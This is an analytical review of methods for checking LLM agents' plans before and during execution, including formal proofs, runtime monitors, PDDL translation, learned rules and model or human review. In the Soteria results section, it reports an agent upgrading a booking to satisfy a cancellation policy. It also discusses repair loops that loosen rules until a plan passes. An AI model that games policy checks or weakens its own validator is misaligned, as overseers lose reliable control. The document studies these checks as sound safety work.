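An agent that cancels flights needs a plan with branches rather than a fixed list of steps, because the right action depends on what it finds in the reservation. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes such a plan in a small programming language. Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, then checks every branch before the agent calls any tool.

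In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and calculates how long ago the customer booked. If the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the plan cancels the reservation. Otherwise it ends with "not permitted". Soteria keeps a formula, Σ(s), that covers all the situations the plan could be in at point s, whereas an ordinary validator follows one known state through the plan. Soteria then checks three things.

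If a branch with condition g calls a tool with prerequisite P, Soteria must prove that P holds in every situation where the plan could take that branch, or formally, that Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.

To verify progress, Soteria must prove that at least one branch is always open. At every point with branch conditions g₁ to gₙ, this means proving that Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. For example, "up to 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" cover every case, but if the second condition were "over 48 hours", the plan would get stuck on a booking made 30 hours ago. Soteria also rejects plans with branches that can never run.

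**Policy.** Rules about the order of calls must hold on every path. Under one airline rule, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it. The example plan never makes this check. Dafny logs the calls on each path and finds a cancellation with no earlier check, so Soteria rejects the plan and sends the model the rule it broke. The model can try again up to eight times.

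A policy can also require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. Ordinary prerequisites can't express this because they only specify what must come before a step.

Soteria proves progress, which means that the plan never gets stuck halfway. This is a weaker property than being able to reach the goal. A plan that always ends with "not permitted" would pass, even though the customer would never get what they asked for.

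#### Results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 airline, retail and general computer tasks (the last from the Toolathlon benchmark). The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without any guard and with Soteria. The share without a guard includes tasks in which the model broke a rule.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% → 60.0% | 27.2% → 35.1% | 11.6% → 11.6% |
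| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% → 62.0% | 37.7% → 45.6% | 14.0% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% → 70.0% | 38.6% → 56.1% | 16.3% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% → 88.0% | 53.5% → 90.4% | 30.2% → 18.6% |

On customer service tasks, every model completed more tasks with Soteria. Much of Opus's gain on retail tasks probably came from having a clear plan rather than from having mistakes blocked. Without Soteria, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, Opus and Haiku completed fewer tasks with Soteria, although many of their runs without it had broken a rule.

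No run with Soteria broke any of the formal rules, but the proofs contributed little to this. Soteria also has a monitor that checks each call during the run, because the agent can depart from its plan. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of runs followed every rule when the agent wrote a plan but nothing checked it. Adding the proofs raised this to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the proofs changed the rate by only two points.

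The test's design also partly guarantees the perfect score, since it counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. In one run without Soteria, an agent upgraded a customer to business class so that it could cancel the booking, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the formula only requires some earlier lookup to show business class, so the agent would have satisfied this condition if it had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

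Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is also uncertain. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success without violations, while AgentSpec, a monitor with no proven plan, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. Soteria had only three planning retries in this comparison, so it might do better with the usual eight.

### Guarantees, false rejections and costs

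All these guarantees are conditional on the rules being right.

| Method | What it guarantees about an accepted plan | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Every step is applicable and the plan achieves the goal | The starting state is complete and nothing else changes it |
| SAGE | Every step is applicable | Its five kinds of fact cover what the actions need |
| Safety contract | No listed danger arises and every guard holds | The contract covers the real hazards |
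| Soteria | Every path meets the tool prerequisites, reaches an end and follows the policy | Tools behave as described and the agent follows the plan |

The methods would stop the bad database plan at different points. Rules like SAGE's would stop it at step four, as a validator does. A safety contract could include the invariant "the old database exists or an archive is off-site", which fails as soon as Delete old takes effect at step three. That would save the data, but the goal is already unreachable by then. A Soteria policy could require every Copy to come after an Upload, and the plan would fail because of its first step.

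On a server with two free slots, that policy would reject five of the six orders that respect the two errands, even though all six work. A search for reachable goals would handle the second slot without a new rule, because it relies on what the steps do rather than on a fixed order.

None of the three papers measures how often its plan checker rejects a good plan. SafeGate rejected six safe commands out of 83, but at the screening stage, not in the plan checker. SAGE's small loss with the larger model could come from false rejections or poor repairs. Soteria can fail to prove a correct plan, because Dafny may run out of time and the planning language doesn't allow loops that return to an earlier point. In one test, the agent produced a fully proven plan in 65 of 68 attempts when it could reuse proven parts for standard procedures, and in 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. Soteria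 also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan, so if a customer asks about a second reservation during a cancellation, it blocks even a harmless lookup.

The rule checks take almost no time. SAGE's takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small onboard computer. The expense comes from the model calls around them, and SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens as a single request for a plan. Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per customer-service task as the same model without a guard, because the agent writes a new plan every time the customer replies. Preparing the rules also took a few hours per domain. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than the unguarded model in every case. For Opus, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 per task, but the number of completed tasks also fell, from 13 to 8 out of 43.

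## Where the rules come from and what they leave out

A validator can only check a plan against the description of the world it is given. A developer can write that description by hand from a tool's interface, a language model can translate it from text, or an agent can build it by trying actions. All three methods produce errors, some much more dangerous than others. The table shows six possible errors for the server with one free slot.

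| Error in the description | What the validator does |
|---|---|
| Copy lacks the prerequisite "slot free" | Accepts Archive, Copy, Upload, Switch, which stops at Copy |
| Copy lacks the effect of filling the slot | Accepts Copy, Archive, Upload, Switch, which reaches a dead end at step one |
| The starting state wrongly includes "archive on server" | Accepts Upload, Copy, Switch, although there is nothing to upload |
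| The goal omits the archive | Accepts Copy, Switch, which leaves no archive |
| Switch has a false prerequisite, "slot free" | Rejects the only order that works |
| Upload lacks the effect of freeing the slot | Rejects the only order that works |

A validator is too lenient if its rules leave out a prerequisite, a fact that a step deletes, or part of the goal, or if they include a starting fact that isn't true. It is too strict if its rules include a prerequisite that doesn't exist or leave out a fact that a step creates. People tend to notice when a validator is too strict because the agent gets stuck, but they may not notice that it is too lenient until the plan has run.

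### Rules written from a tool's interface

An interface usually lists a tool's name and inputs. For Copy, it might list a source and a target but not mention that the tool needs a free slot. The developer has to learn such conditions from documentation, past errors or knowledge of the server, and will tend to write rules for the failures that come to mind. A rule that "terraform destroy" needs a state file would not have blocked the command in the DataTalks.Club incident, because the wrong state file would have satisfied it.

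*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to guess rules without testing them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prerequisites and effects of ten actions in ALFRED, the household simulator on which ALFWorld is based. Compared with an expert's rules, theirs had F1 scores of 71% and 76%, yet a planner using them completed none of the tasks. One wrong condition on a common action, such as picking something up, can spoil nearly every plan. A human developer would probably do better than these models, but could also write rules that are mostly correct and still useless for planning.

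### Rules translated by a language model

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates a task described in ordinary language into PDDL. A language model lists the objects, goals and constraints in a structured file and writes the PDDL from it. A conventional planner then searches for a plan, and a validator reports errors. The model reads the logs and chooses a helper to repair the PDDL, for example one that fixes syntax or one that looks for missing constraints. This repeats for up to four rounds, and then another model translates the plan into ordinary language.

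A 2026 revision of the paper compares this system with the same models working alone. The first four rows below cover planning puzzles from PlanBench, and the last three cover everyday scheduling tasks from Google's Natural Plan benchmark.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
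| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The system greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the puzzles but not those of Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. GPT-5.4's scores without the system are suspiciously low. It averaged 28% on the four puzzles, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, so the team may have run GPT-5.4 with little reasoning. GPT-5-mini's rise to 91.6% with the system is probably a fairer indication of how much translation helps.

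Small differences in the table mean little because GPT-5-mini graded the answers. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same answers three times, one score varied by 12 points.

#### Where translation still fails

In trip planning, an ambiguous request can produce the wrong rules. The benchmark counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city the traveller was leaving. A trip with three days in each of three cities, including two travel days, takes 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7 days under the benchmark's reading and nine under the models' reading. A planner given the models' reading and a seven-day limit will correctly report that no plan exists, and more searching would not help.

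In Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, the system raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 0% to 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 5.2% to 53.3%, but GPT-4o solved no problems with or without it. The planner may have caused some of these failures, since conventional planners also struggle with Childsnack even when they start from correct PDDL.

In Sokoban, translation sometimes lowered the solve rate. On straight corridors of 90 to 100 squares, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the system. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5-mini rose from about 13% to 34%. The likely cause of the drops is the one Monti and colleagues found, that models describe a corridor of the wrong length.

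#### How a wrong translation approves a bad plan

One of the calendar tasks asks for a one-hour meeting between Michelle, Steven and Jerry on a Monday. Their appointments leave only one possible time, from 14:30 to 15:30. If the translation omits Jerry's appointment from 10:00 to 11:00, the planner can choose 9:30 to 10:30, which overlaps with that appointment. The validator will accept this plan because it reads the same faulty file as the planner, and the plan satisfies every constraint in that file.

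Repairing the PDDL until a plan passes can add errors of this kind, because loosening the rules is one way to make a plan pass. La Malfa and colleagues seem aware of this danger, since they instruct the model to watch for "lax goal conditions" and for constraints that the PDDL postpones instead of enforcing.

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) extended the system with a small trained model that chooses the repairs, which cut the cost of choosing them from about $0.18 to $0.004 per task. It also added a helper that suggests missing starting facts, which is useful when the translation omitted one. But the same kind of repair could add "archive on server" and let an impossible upload pass.

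Their measure of success would not reveal such a mistake, because a task counts as solved when the validator accepts the plan under PDDL that the system itself wrote. By this measure, their system solved 88.8% of Natural Plan tasks, compared with 51.5% for the version run by GPT-5-mini. But 51.5% is also the average that La Malfa and colleagues obtained by comparing plans with reference answers. The other baseline averages on PlanBench and Natural Plan also match the earlier paper's, so the comparison may mix two measures.

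A developer can catch some of these errors by running the validator on plans whose real outcome is known. If the validator accepts the plan Copy, Archive, Upload, Switch, the description does not track the slot correctly.

### Rules learned by trying actions

Trying an action tests a rule against the tool itself. If every prerequisite is a fact that must be present, an action that works in state s has all its prerequisites in s, and an action that fails in s is missing at least one of them.

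Two trials can therefore show that Copy needs a free slot. Copy works in the starting state, {old database, slot free, traffic on old}, so it needs nothing beyond those three facts. It fails straight after Archive, when the slot is no longer free but the other two facts still hold, so "slot free" must be a prerequisite.

PSALM-V automates this kind of reasoning for agents that see their surroundings through images:

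1. A model writes a task file with the objects, the starting state and the goal.
2. A model proposes a plan. The program simulates the first five steps under its current rules and has the model replace any step that breaks them.
3. The agent carries out the plan until an action fails or the plan ends.
4. A model checks whether wrong facts in the task file caused the failure. If so, it corrects them and returns to step 2. Otherwise it guesses which prerequisite was unmet or which part of the goal was missed.
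5. A model uses the results to predict each action's prerequisites and effects, and the program updates its belief in each prediction.
6. The program draws a set of rules according to these beliefs, and a conventional planner searches for a plan. If there is no plan, or the plan fails when the agent runs it, the process returns to step 2.

A belief is the probability that the program will include a condition in its rules. It starts at 1 when a model first predicts the condition. In each later round the program multiplies it by 0.8, then adds 0.2 if the model predicts the condition again or subtracts 0.14 if the model predicts the opposite. After one round, a belief of 1 falls to 0.8 if the model predicts neither and to 0.66 if it predicts the opposite, so one misread failure doesn't erase a correct rule.

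In ALFRED, the learned rules reached an F1 score of 91%, and the agent completed 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it planned directly, without PDDL. Without the explanations of failures, the F1 score in ALFRED fell to 64%, and learning the rules of a simple combat game took 1,097 steps instead of 135.

Zhu and colleagues still had to supply the action names, the object types and the list of conditions that could be true or false. PSALM-V can learn that Copy needs a free slot, but only if "slot free" is on that list.

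#### Learning the facts about a particular place

A system can apply correct rules to wrong facts. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives its system the PDDL rules and has it learn about the objects in each scene. A model first describes the scene from images and writes a plan. A validator checks the plan and lists the missing facts, and the agent also tries the plan in a simulator. If the agent fails to pick up an object that the description lists as graspable, for example, the model can correct the description. It then revises the plan and tries again.

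A memory records which facts were often missing when an action failed, and which step usually came before that action in successful plans. The system rates a memory as more reliable if using it removes the failure or moves the first failure to a later step.

The two sources of feedback correct different mistakes. The validator can identify an unmet prerequisite but can't determine whether the plan or the description is wrong. If it reports that a cup isn't graspable, the easiest fix is to mark the cup as graspable in the description. Zhan and colleagues warn that changing the description based only on the validator's report can make it less accurate. Trying the action shows which one is wrong, although a failure often doesn't reveal the reason.

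When new actions and dependencies appeared over time, SCOPE completed 87.6% of the simpler household tasks in VirtualHome, while NESYC, an earlier system that relies on a conventional planner, completed 56.3%. When nothing changed except through the agent's own actions, NESYC did slightly better, completing 90.1% against SCOPE's 88.2%. A description that was once good enough can fail when the tools change, and rules written by hand have the same problem.

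Finding a plan is weak evidence that the description behind it is complete. In the simpler VirtualHome scenes, a planner could find a valid plan from SCOPE's description in 95.8% of tasks, although the description contained only 65.5% of the relevant facts. The missing facts may be the ones that would have ruled the plan out.

#### When trials cannot be undone

PSALM-V needed 24 resets and 158 executed steps to learn the rules of ALFRED. A reset returns the simulator to its starting state. Zhan and colleagues also reset the environment for each task but kept what the system had learned.

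On the server, the two trials that revealed Copy's prerequisite need a reset between them, because the first, running Copy from the starting state, makes it impossible to create the archive. Without a reset, an agent would have learned something true about Copy but been unable to finish its task. Learning by trial that "terraform destroy" needs the right state file would do even more damage.

PSALM-V also learned the rules of Blocksworld on a real robot arm without resets, after an average of 9.3 steps. In Blocksworld, though, the robot can restack a misplaced block. When actions can't be undone, it makes sense to experiment on a disposable copy of the system, but what the agent learns there holds only as far as the copy matches the original. For example, an agent practicing on a test server with two free slots would never discover the problem with running Copy first.

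The result of an action is also harder to determine outside a simulator. Zhan and colleagues note that a simulator can report directly that an object was not found, whereas a robot has to infer this from its sensors. An action that succeeds but causes hidden harm produces no failure to learn from.

### Correct rules that leave something out

Suppose a robot slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the same unwashed board for salad. Every action works, but the salad is unsafe to eat. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a *latent failure*, one that breaks no prerequisite and gives no signal when it happens. It uses the term *immediate failure* for cases where an action's prerequisites don't hold.

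SIMMER simulates a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 kinds of object, taken from online recipes. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the rules and the team corrected them by hand. Many of the rules are correct but incomplete. For example, the rule for putting something on a surface requires only that the robot is holding it, not that the surface is clean.

Six models each wrote plans for 100 recipes, which take 26.6 actions on average. A program checked each step's prerequisites and tracked changes that the models received no feedback about, such as contamination spreading from meat to a board and then to other food. After the last step, it checked for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

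The last two columns below, derived from the published counts, show how many plans would have passed a check of prerequisites alone and how many of those still had a latent failure.

| Model | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans that broke no prerequisite | Of these, with a latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 26 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 34 | 17 |
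| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 15 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 1 | 0 |

Latent failures occurred in 29% to 56% of plans, but most of those plans also broke a stated prerequisite, so a validator would have stopped them. More worryingly, 38 of the 81 plans that broke no prerequisite (47%) had a latent failure. Depending on the model, 20% to 45% of plans contained a latent failure that the robot could not have repaired.

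These rates probably overstate how often the models would fail with full reasoning, because GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort and Llama and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off.

Many latent failures are ordinary ordering errors. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the robot handles raw bacon and then picks up bread without washing its hands. In a better plan, the robot handles the bread and cheese first. In terms of causal links, the bacon step destroys the condition "clean hands" before the bread step needs it, but no rule required clean hands for the bread step. With that rule added, a validator would catch the error, so whether a failure is latent depends on which rules the validator has.

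#### Feedback on the wrong rules

Compared with writing the whole plan in advance, working as a ReAct agent with an update on the kitchen after every step cut GPT-5.4's immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan but raised its latent failures from 1.11 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent got no warning about hidden hazards, and that its extra actions to fix visible errors created more such hazards. Only 10% of its plans were free of both kinds of failure, compared with 13% when it planned in advance.

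GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54% with a longer prompt, which instructed it to predict the effects of each action and check for hazards such as unwashed hands and shared cutting boards. However, the team also raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, so the prompt may account for only part of the gain.

In separate tests of the prompt's parts, asking GPT-5.4 only to keep track of the state cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. Asking it only to check for hazards halved latent failures to 0.55. Careful tracking doesn't help with facts the model leaves out of the state, and the hazard checks worked by naming those facts.

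Lu and colleagues also tried LLM+P, an earlier method that translates a task into PDDL for a planner. It produced no plan for any of the 100 recipes. They attribute this to constraints that the translation could not capture, but omitting constraints normally makes a plan easier to find. Faulty PDDL or missing starting facts seem more likely causes.

SIMMER's rules have gaps too. In one example from the paper, the robot can mix and bake a cake without baking powder, but the cake will not rise. The final checks in the published pseudocode would pass that cake because it is clean and cooked and the oven is off. The paper also mentions the spread of heat and chemical changes as things that simpler simulators miss, but its clearest evidence concerns contamination. Nobody knows how many hazards neither the prerequisites nor the audit covers.

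### An archive that nobody can restore

The valid plan for the server (Archive, Upload, Copy, Switch) leaves an archive off-site. Suppose the archive is damaged, or its only decryption key was on a disk that somebody has since erased. All four steps still succeed and the goal holds as written, but the archive is useless. The description records whether an archive exists but not whether anyone can restore it. Grigorev ran a similar risk with his backups.

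The obvious repair is to add a step called Test, which restores the archive into the free slot and then clears the slot. Test requires "archive off-site" and "slot free", and it makes "archive tested" true, which the goal now requires. Test must come before Copy, because Copy fills the slot, so the order is Archive, Upload, Test, Copy, Switch.

But the validator would also accept Archive, Upload, Copy, Switch, Delete old, Test, because deleting the old database frees the slot. In this plan the agent tests the archive only after deleting the original. The validator does not flag this order because Test always succeeds in the description, although a real test might fail.

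Adding one rule, that Delete old requires "archive tested", fixes this plan. A developer would write that rule only after thinking about what happens when the test fails, and nothing in the PDDL description would prompt them to do so.

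## Review of plans by models and by people

The model that wrote a plan, another model or a person can review it and sometimes notice a danger that a set of rules leaves out, such as testing an archive only after deleting the original. To prevent damage, the review has to come before the first step runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety checks, points out that this is possible only when the complete plan exists in advance.

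### A model that reviews its own plan

Early results from having models review their own plans were poor. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 write a plan, judge it and try again until it approved its own answer or reached 15 rounds. On 100 Blocksworld tasks, self-review raised success from 40% to 55%, while feedback from the validator VAL raised it to 87%. When the names in the tasks were disguised, self-review lowered success from 4% to zero.

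The team also tested GPT-4's judgements separately, on 500 plans for each version of Blocksworld. With ordinary names, it approved 64 of 345 invalid plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones, so about a third of the plans it approved were invalid. These counts imply an accuracy of 82%, but the paper gives 72%, so one of the figures must be wrong. With disguised names, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Its accuracy was still 79.6%, because most of the plans were invalid and rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. In its written criticisms, GPT-4 often misstated whether a step's prerequisites held.

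Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and most of the benefit comes from making many attempts with a reliable checker. Their Blocksworld results fit this conclusion less well than their results on other puzzles. GPT-4 solved 60% of Blocksworld tasks when the feedback from VAL was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback identified the first inapplicable step.

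In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results by having the model check its plan as a validator would. For each step, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to look up the prerequisites, check whether they held and write out the resulting state. If it found a fault, it wrote a new plan, up to ten times. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model reviewed each plan five times and took a majority vote. Success was 91.5% when VAL, a plan validation program, reviewed the plans instead.

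The team then removed parts of the review instructions, using tasks with up to seven blocks.

| Instructions for the review | Valid plans before review | Valid plans after review |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, with instructions to check prerequisites and write out each new state | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The same instructions without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only a request to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
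| Only a request to verify the plan by reasoning | 56.1% | 57.5% |

A general request to check the plan achieved almost nothing. Different instructions may therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies, though the studies also used different models. The critic that failed to help the agents tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues was also at a disadvantage because it could not query the current state.

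Most of the errors that remained in the study by Bohnet and colleagues were invalid plans that the model had approved. More rounds do little to fix this, because the process stops as soon as the model approves a plan. Suppose a share v of all drafts are valid, and the reviewer approves a share f of the invalid drafts and rejects a share r of the valid ones. If each draft is independent and the model continues until one passes, the share of approved plans that are valid is

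v(1 − r) / (v(1 − r) + (1 − v)f).

If half of a model's draft plans are valid, and the reviewer approves every valid draft and 20% of the invalid ones, then 83% of approved plans are valid, however many rounds the model gets. If the reviewer approves only 5% of invalid drafts, this rises to 95%. These figures assume that drafts are independent, which real drafts are not, because a model can repeat an error that it also fails to detect.

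In more recent tests, self-review has sometimes added nothing. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 criticize and revise its own plans for five rounds. In Blocksworld, 49% of the resulting plans were executable, compared with 10% when the model was simply asked for a plan. But with a more structured prompt and no review, 50% were executable, so the gain may have come from making the model work more carefully. In a 10 × 10 maze, 3% of plans were executable with or without self-review.

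### Another model as the reviewer

Newer models can judge small puzzle plans almost perfectly. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort. GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of valid plans. It rejected nearly a third of the valid plans, while about 97% of the plans it approved were valid.

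GPT-5's result makes the findings about GPT-4 look out of date for this kind of task, as the tests by Corrêa and colleagues did for writing plans. But PlanBench states every rule and describes the whole starting state. A reviewer that can follow stated prerequisites may not notice that a rule is missing or that a server has only one free slot.

There is little evidence from less artificial tasks. In a pilot study, *VReAct* (2026) added a model that judged plans before an agent carried them out, and it rejected all five. The rejections may have been sensible, since only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. But because the model accepted no plans, the pilot doesn't show whether it can tell a good plan from a bad one. Model judges can also be inconsistent, as GPT-5-mini was when it graded answers for La Malfa and colleagues.

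A reviewer can also be a smaller model trained for the job. *GNNVerifier* (2026) represents a plan as a graph and trains a neural network to score the whole plan, each step and each connection between steps. The training examples are deliberately altered versions of correct plans. Scoring connections helps find dependency errors because every step can be sensible while the connections between them are wrong. The network's feedback helped language models correct their plans, but the network evaluates only the written plan and gets no signals from real tools.

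None of these studies asked both the model that wrote a plan and a different model to review it, so it is unclear how much a second model adds beyond the benefit of careful checking.

### Translating a plan for a model checker

Ramani and colleagues also had the language models translate each plan into a form that NuSMV could check. NuSMV is a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can pass through and tests whether a stated property holds. The "model" in "model checker" is a description of the system, not a language model.

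The translation represents a plan as a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is the set of states, S₀ contains the possible starting states, R lists the permitted moves between states, and L records which facts hold in each state. In NuSMV's language, each fact becomes a variable that is true or false. A further variable, "stage", counts through the steps. Each step's prerequisites become conditions on the changes it makes. For example, if Copy is the fourth step of a plan for the server with one free slot, the translation could contain:

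```
next(new_database) := case
  stage = s3 & old_database & slot_free : TRUE;
  TRUE : new_database;
esac;
```

The first condition makes "new database" true at Copy's stage if the prerequisites hold. Otherwise, the fact keeps its old value. The goal becomes the formula F(goal), meaning that the goal holds at some point.

The table compares translation with direct judgement. The last three columns leave out plans for which the model checker gave no usable answer.

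| Model and method | No usable answer | Correct verdicts | Approved plans that were valid | Valid plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5, translation | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |

Translation made both models less accurate, and GPT-5 took about three times as long with it. Counting unusable answers as failures, GPT-5 handled about 89% of plans correctly. Some translations were malformed, and others passed the check without fully representing the original plan. Ramani and colleagues value translation for its formal guarantees, but these apply to the translated plan, which may differ from the plan the agent will run.

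If a translation follows their description literally, it can also hide an inapplicable step. Suppose the server plan is Switch, Archive, Upload, Copy, Switch. The first Switch is impossible because there is no new database. In the translation, its conditions are false, so it changes nothing and the plan moves on. The other four steps then reach the goal, and F(goal) holds. A validator would reject this plan at step one. The translation could do the same with an extra property for each step, such as

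G(stage = s3 → old_database ∧ slot_free),

where G means "in every state". GPT-5's translations led to very few wrong approvals, so this problem was probably rare in the test. The study only distinguishes valid from invalid plans, so it can't show whether the models missed ordering errors more often than missing steps.

### Finding the failing step and correcting it

A reviewer that rejects a plan should ideally also say which step is wrong and what to do instead. Kumar and Cohen tested a method that does this on practice tasks and saves the corrections for later:

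1. A language model writes a plan as a structured record, with its answers to questions such as which actions are applicable in a given state.
2. A simulator runs the plan and finds the first inapplicable step.
3. A planner or simulator supplies the right answer for that state, such as the list of applicable actions.
4. The system adds this answer to the prompt as an example for future tasks.

After 60 practice tasks, the share of DeepSeek V3's plans that were executable rose from 50% to 68% in Blocksworld and from 19% to 46% in Sokoban with one movable box. In Sokoban, however, the share of plans that also reached the goal rose only from 13% to 20%.

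Correcting the first inapplicable step may not be enough. In the server plan Copy, Switch, Archive, Upload, the first inapplicable step is Archive, but Copy already makes the goal unreachable. For Sokoban and the other grid puzzles, the method could also correct the first applicable step that did not belong to a shortest solution. In the server plan, that would be Copy, the one that needs changing. In Blocksworld, the team corrected only inapplicable steps.

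With 210 practice tasks in a Sokoban-style domain, the share of executable plans that entered a dead end fell from 50% to 10%. But the paper elsewhere describes this domain as having no movable boxes, so it is unclear what the dead ends were.

Language models were less reliable than programs at supplying corrections. In a maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, 55% of plans were valid after correct answers from a program. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the answers, 35% were valid, the same as with half of the program's answers randomly corrupted. Because the simulator found the failing step in every version, the experiment tests only whether a model can correct an error once it knows the location. Kumar and Cohen cite earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to locate reasoning errors that they could correct when told where to look.

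### People who inspect and edit plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about human review. In the study, 248 people recruited online worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5 on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, by changing the text or by adding, deleting or splitting steps. The others could only view it. Some people in each group could correct the agent's actions during the run.

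Three of the plans were flawed. The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions in one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. The credit card plan left out a search for the full card number, and the repair plan ended with an unnecessary step. The team rated plans from 1 to 5. The trust figures below come from the participants who could not edit and combine the published averages for two groups.

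| Task | Flaw in the plan | Quality before editing | Quality after editing (two groups) | Trusted the unedited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two actions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 84% |
| Credit card | Missing step | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 84% |
| Television repair | Unnecessary step | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 94% |
| Alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% |
| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 86% |
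| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 81% |

On average, participants trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87% of the time. Editing made all three correct plans worse and improved only the currency plan, whose success rate rose from zero to only between 10% and 13% because most participants did not split the step.

Editing did not improve the plan with the missing step, which is the closest of the six to a dependency error. The interface may have made this plan harder to fix, since participants could delete an existing step with a button but had to think of the missing one themselves. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. When participants could not edit the plan with the missing step, 72% to 78% of runs still succeeded, perhaps because the agent sometimes made up for the gap.

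These participants were crowdworkers who had no personal stake in the tasks and earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each high-quality plan or correct result. Someone reviewing changes to their own server would probably take more care. One participant wrote that planning was challenging and that the default plans mostly "looked fine". Professionals could also be tempted to accept a plan because it looks fine.

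#### Asking about assumptions

Prompting people to question a plan can help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One plan had an incorrect step, one had a missing step and one had irrelevant steps. Before giving their final assessment, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step. Others had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

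The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so people's preferences may be a poor guide to which kind of review works. Asking both questions may have worked no better than asking one, and may have worked worse. Participants also saw a finished draft containing the same error as the plan, which may have made the error easier to notice than it would be in a plan that has not yet run.

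Microsoft's agent interface *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets users work on the plan with the agent before the agent starts work on the task. Twelve people already familiar with agents tried the interface for an hour and found it useful for a variety of tasks, especially gathering information. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often such editing catches a flawed plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an hour-long study of the same interface with 12 employees of a large technology company, who may be the same people.

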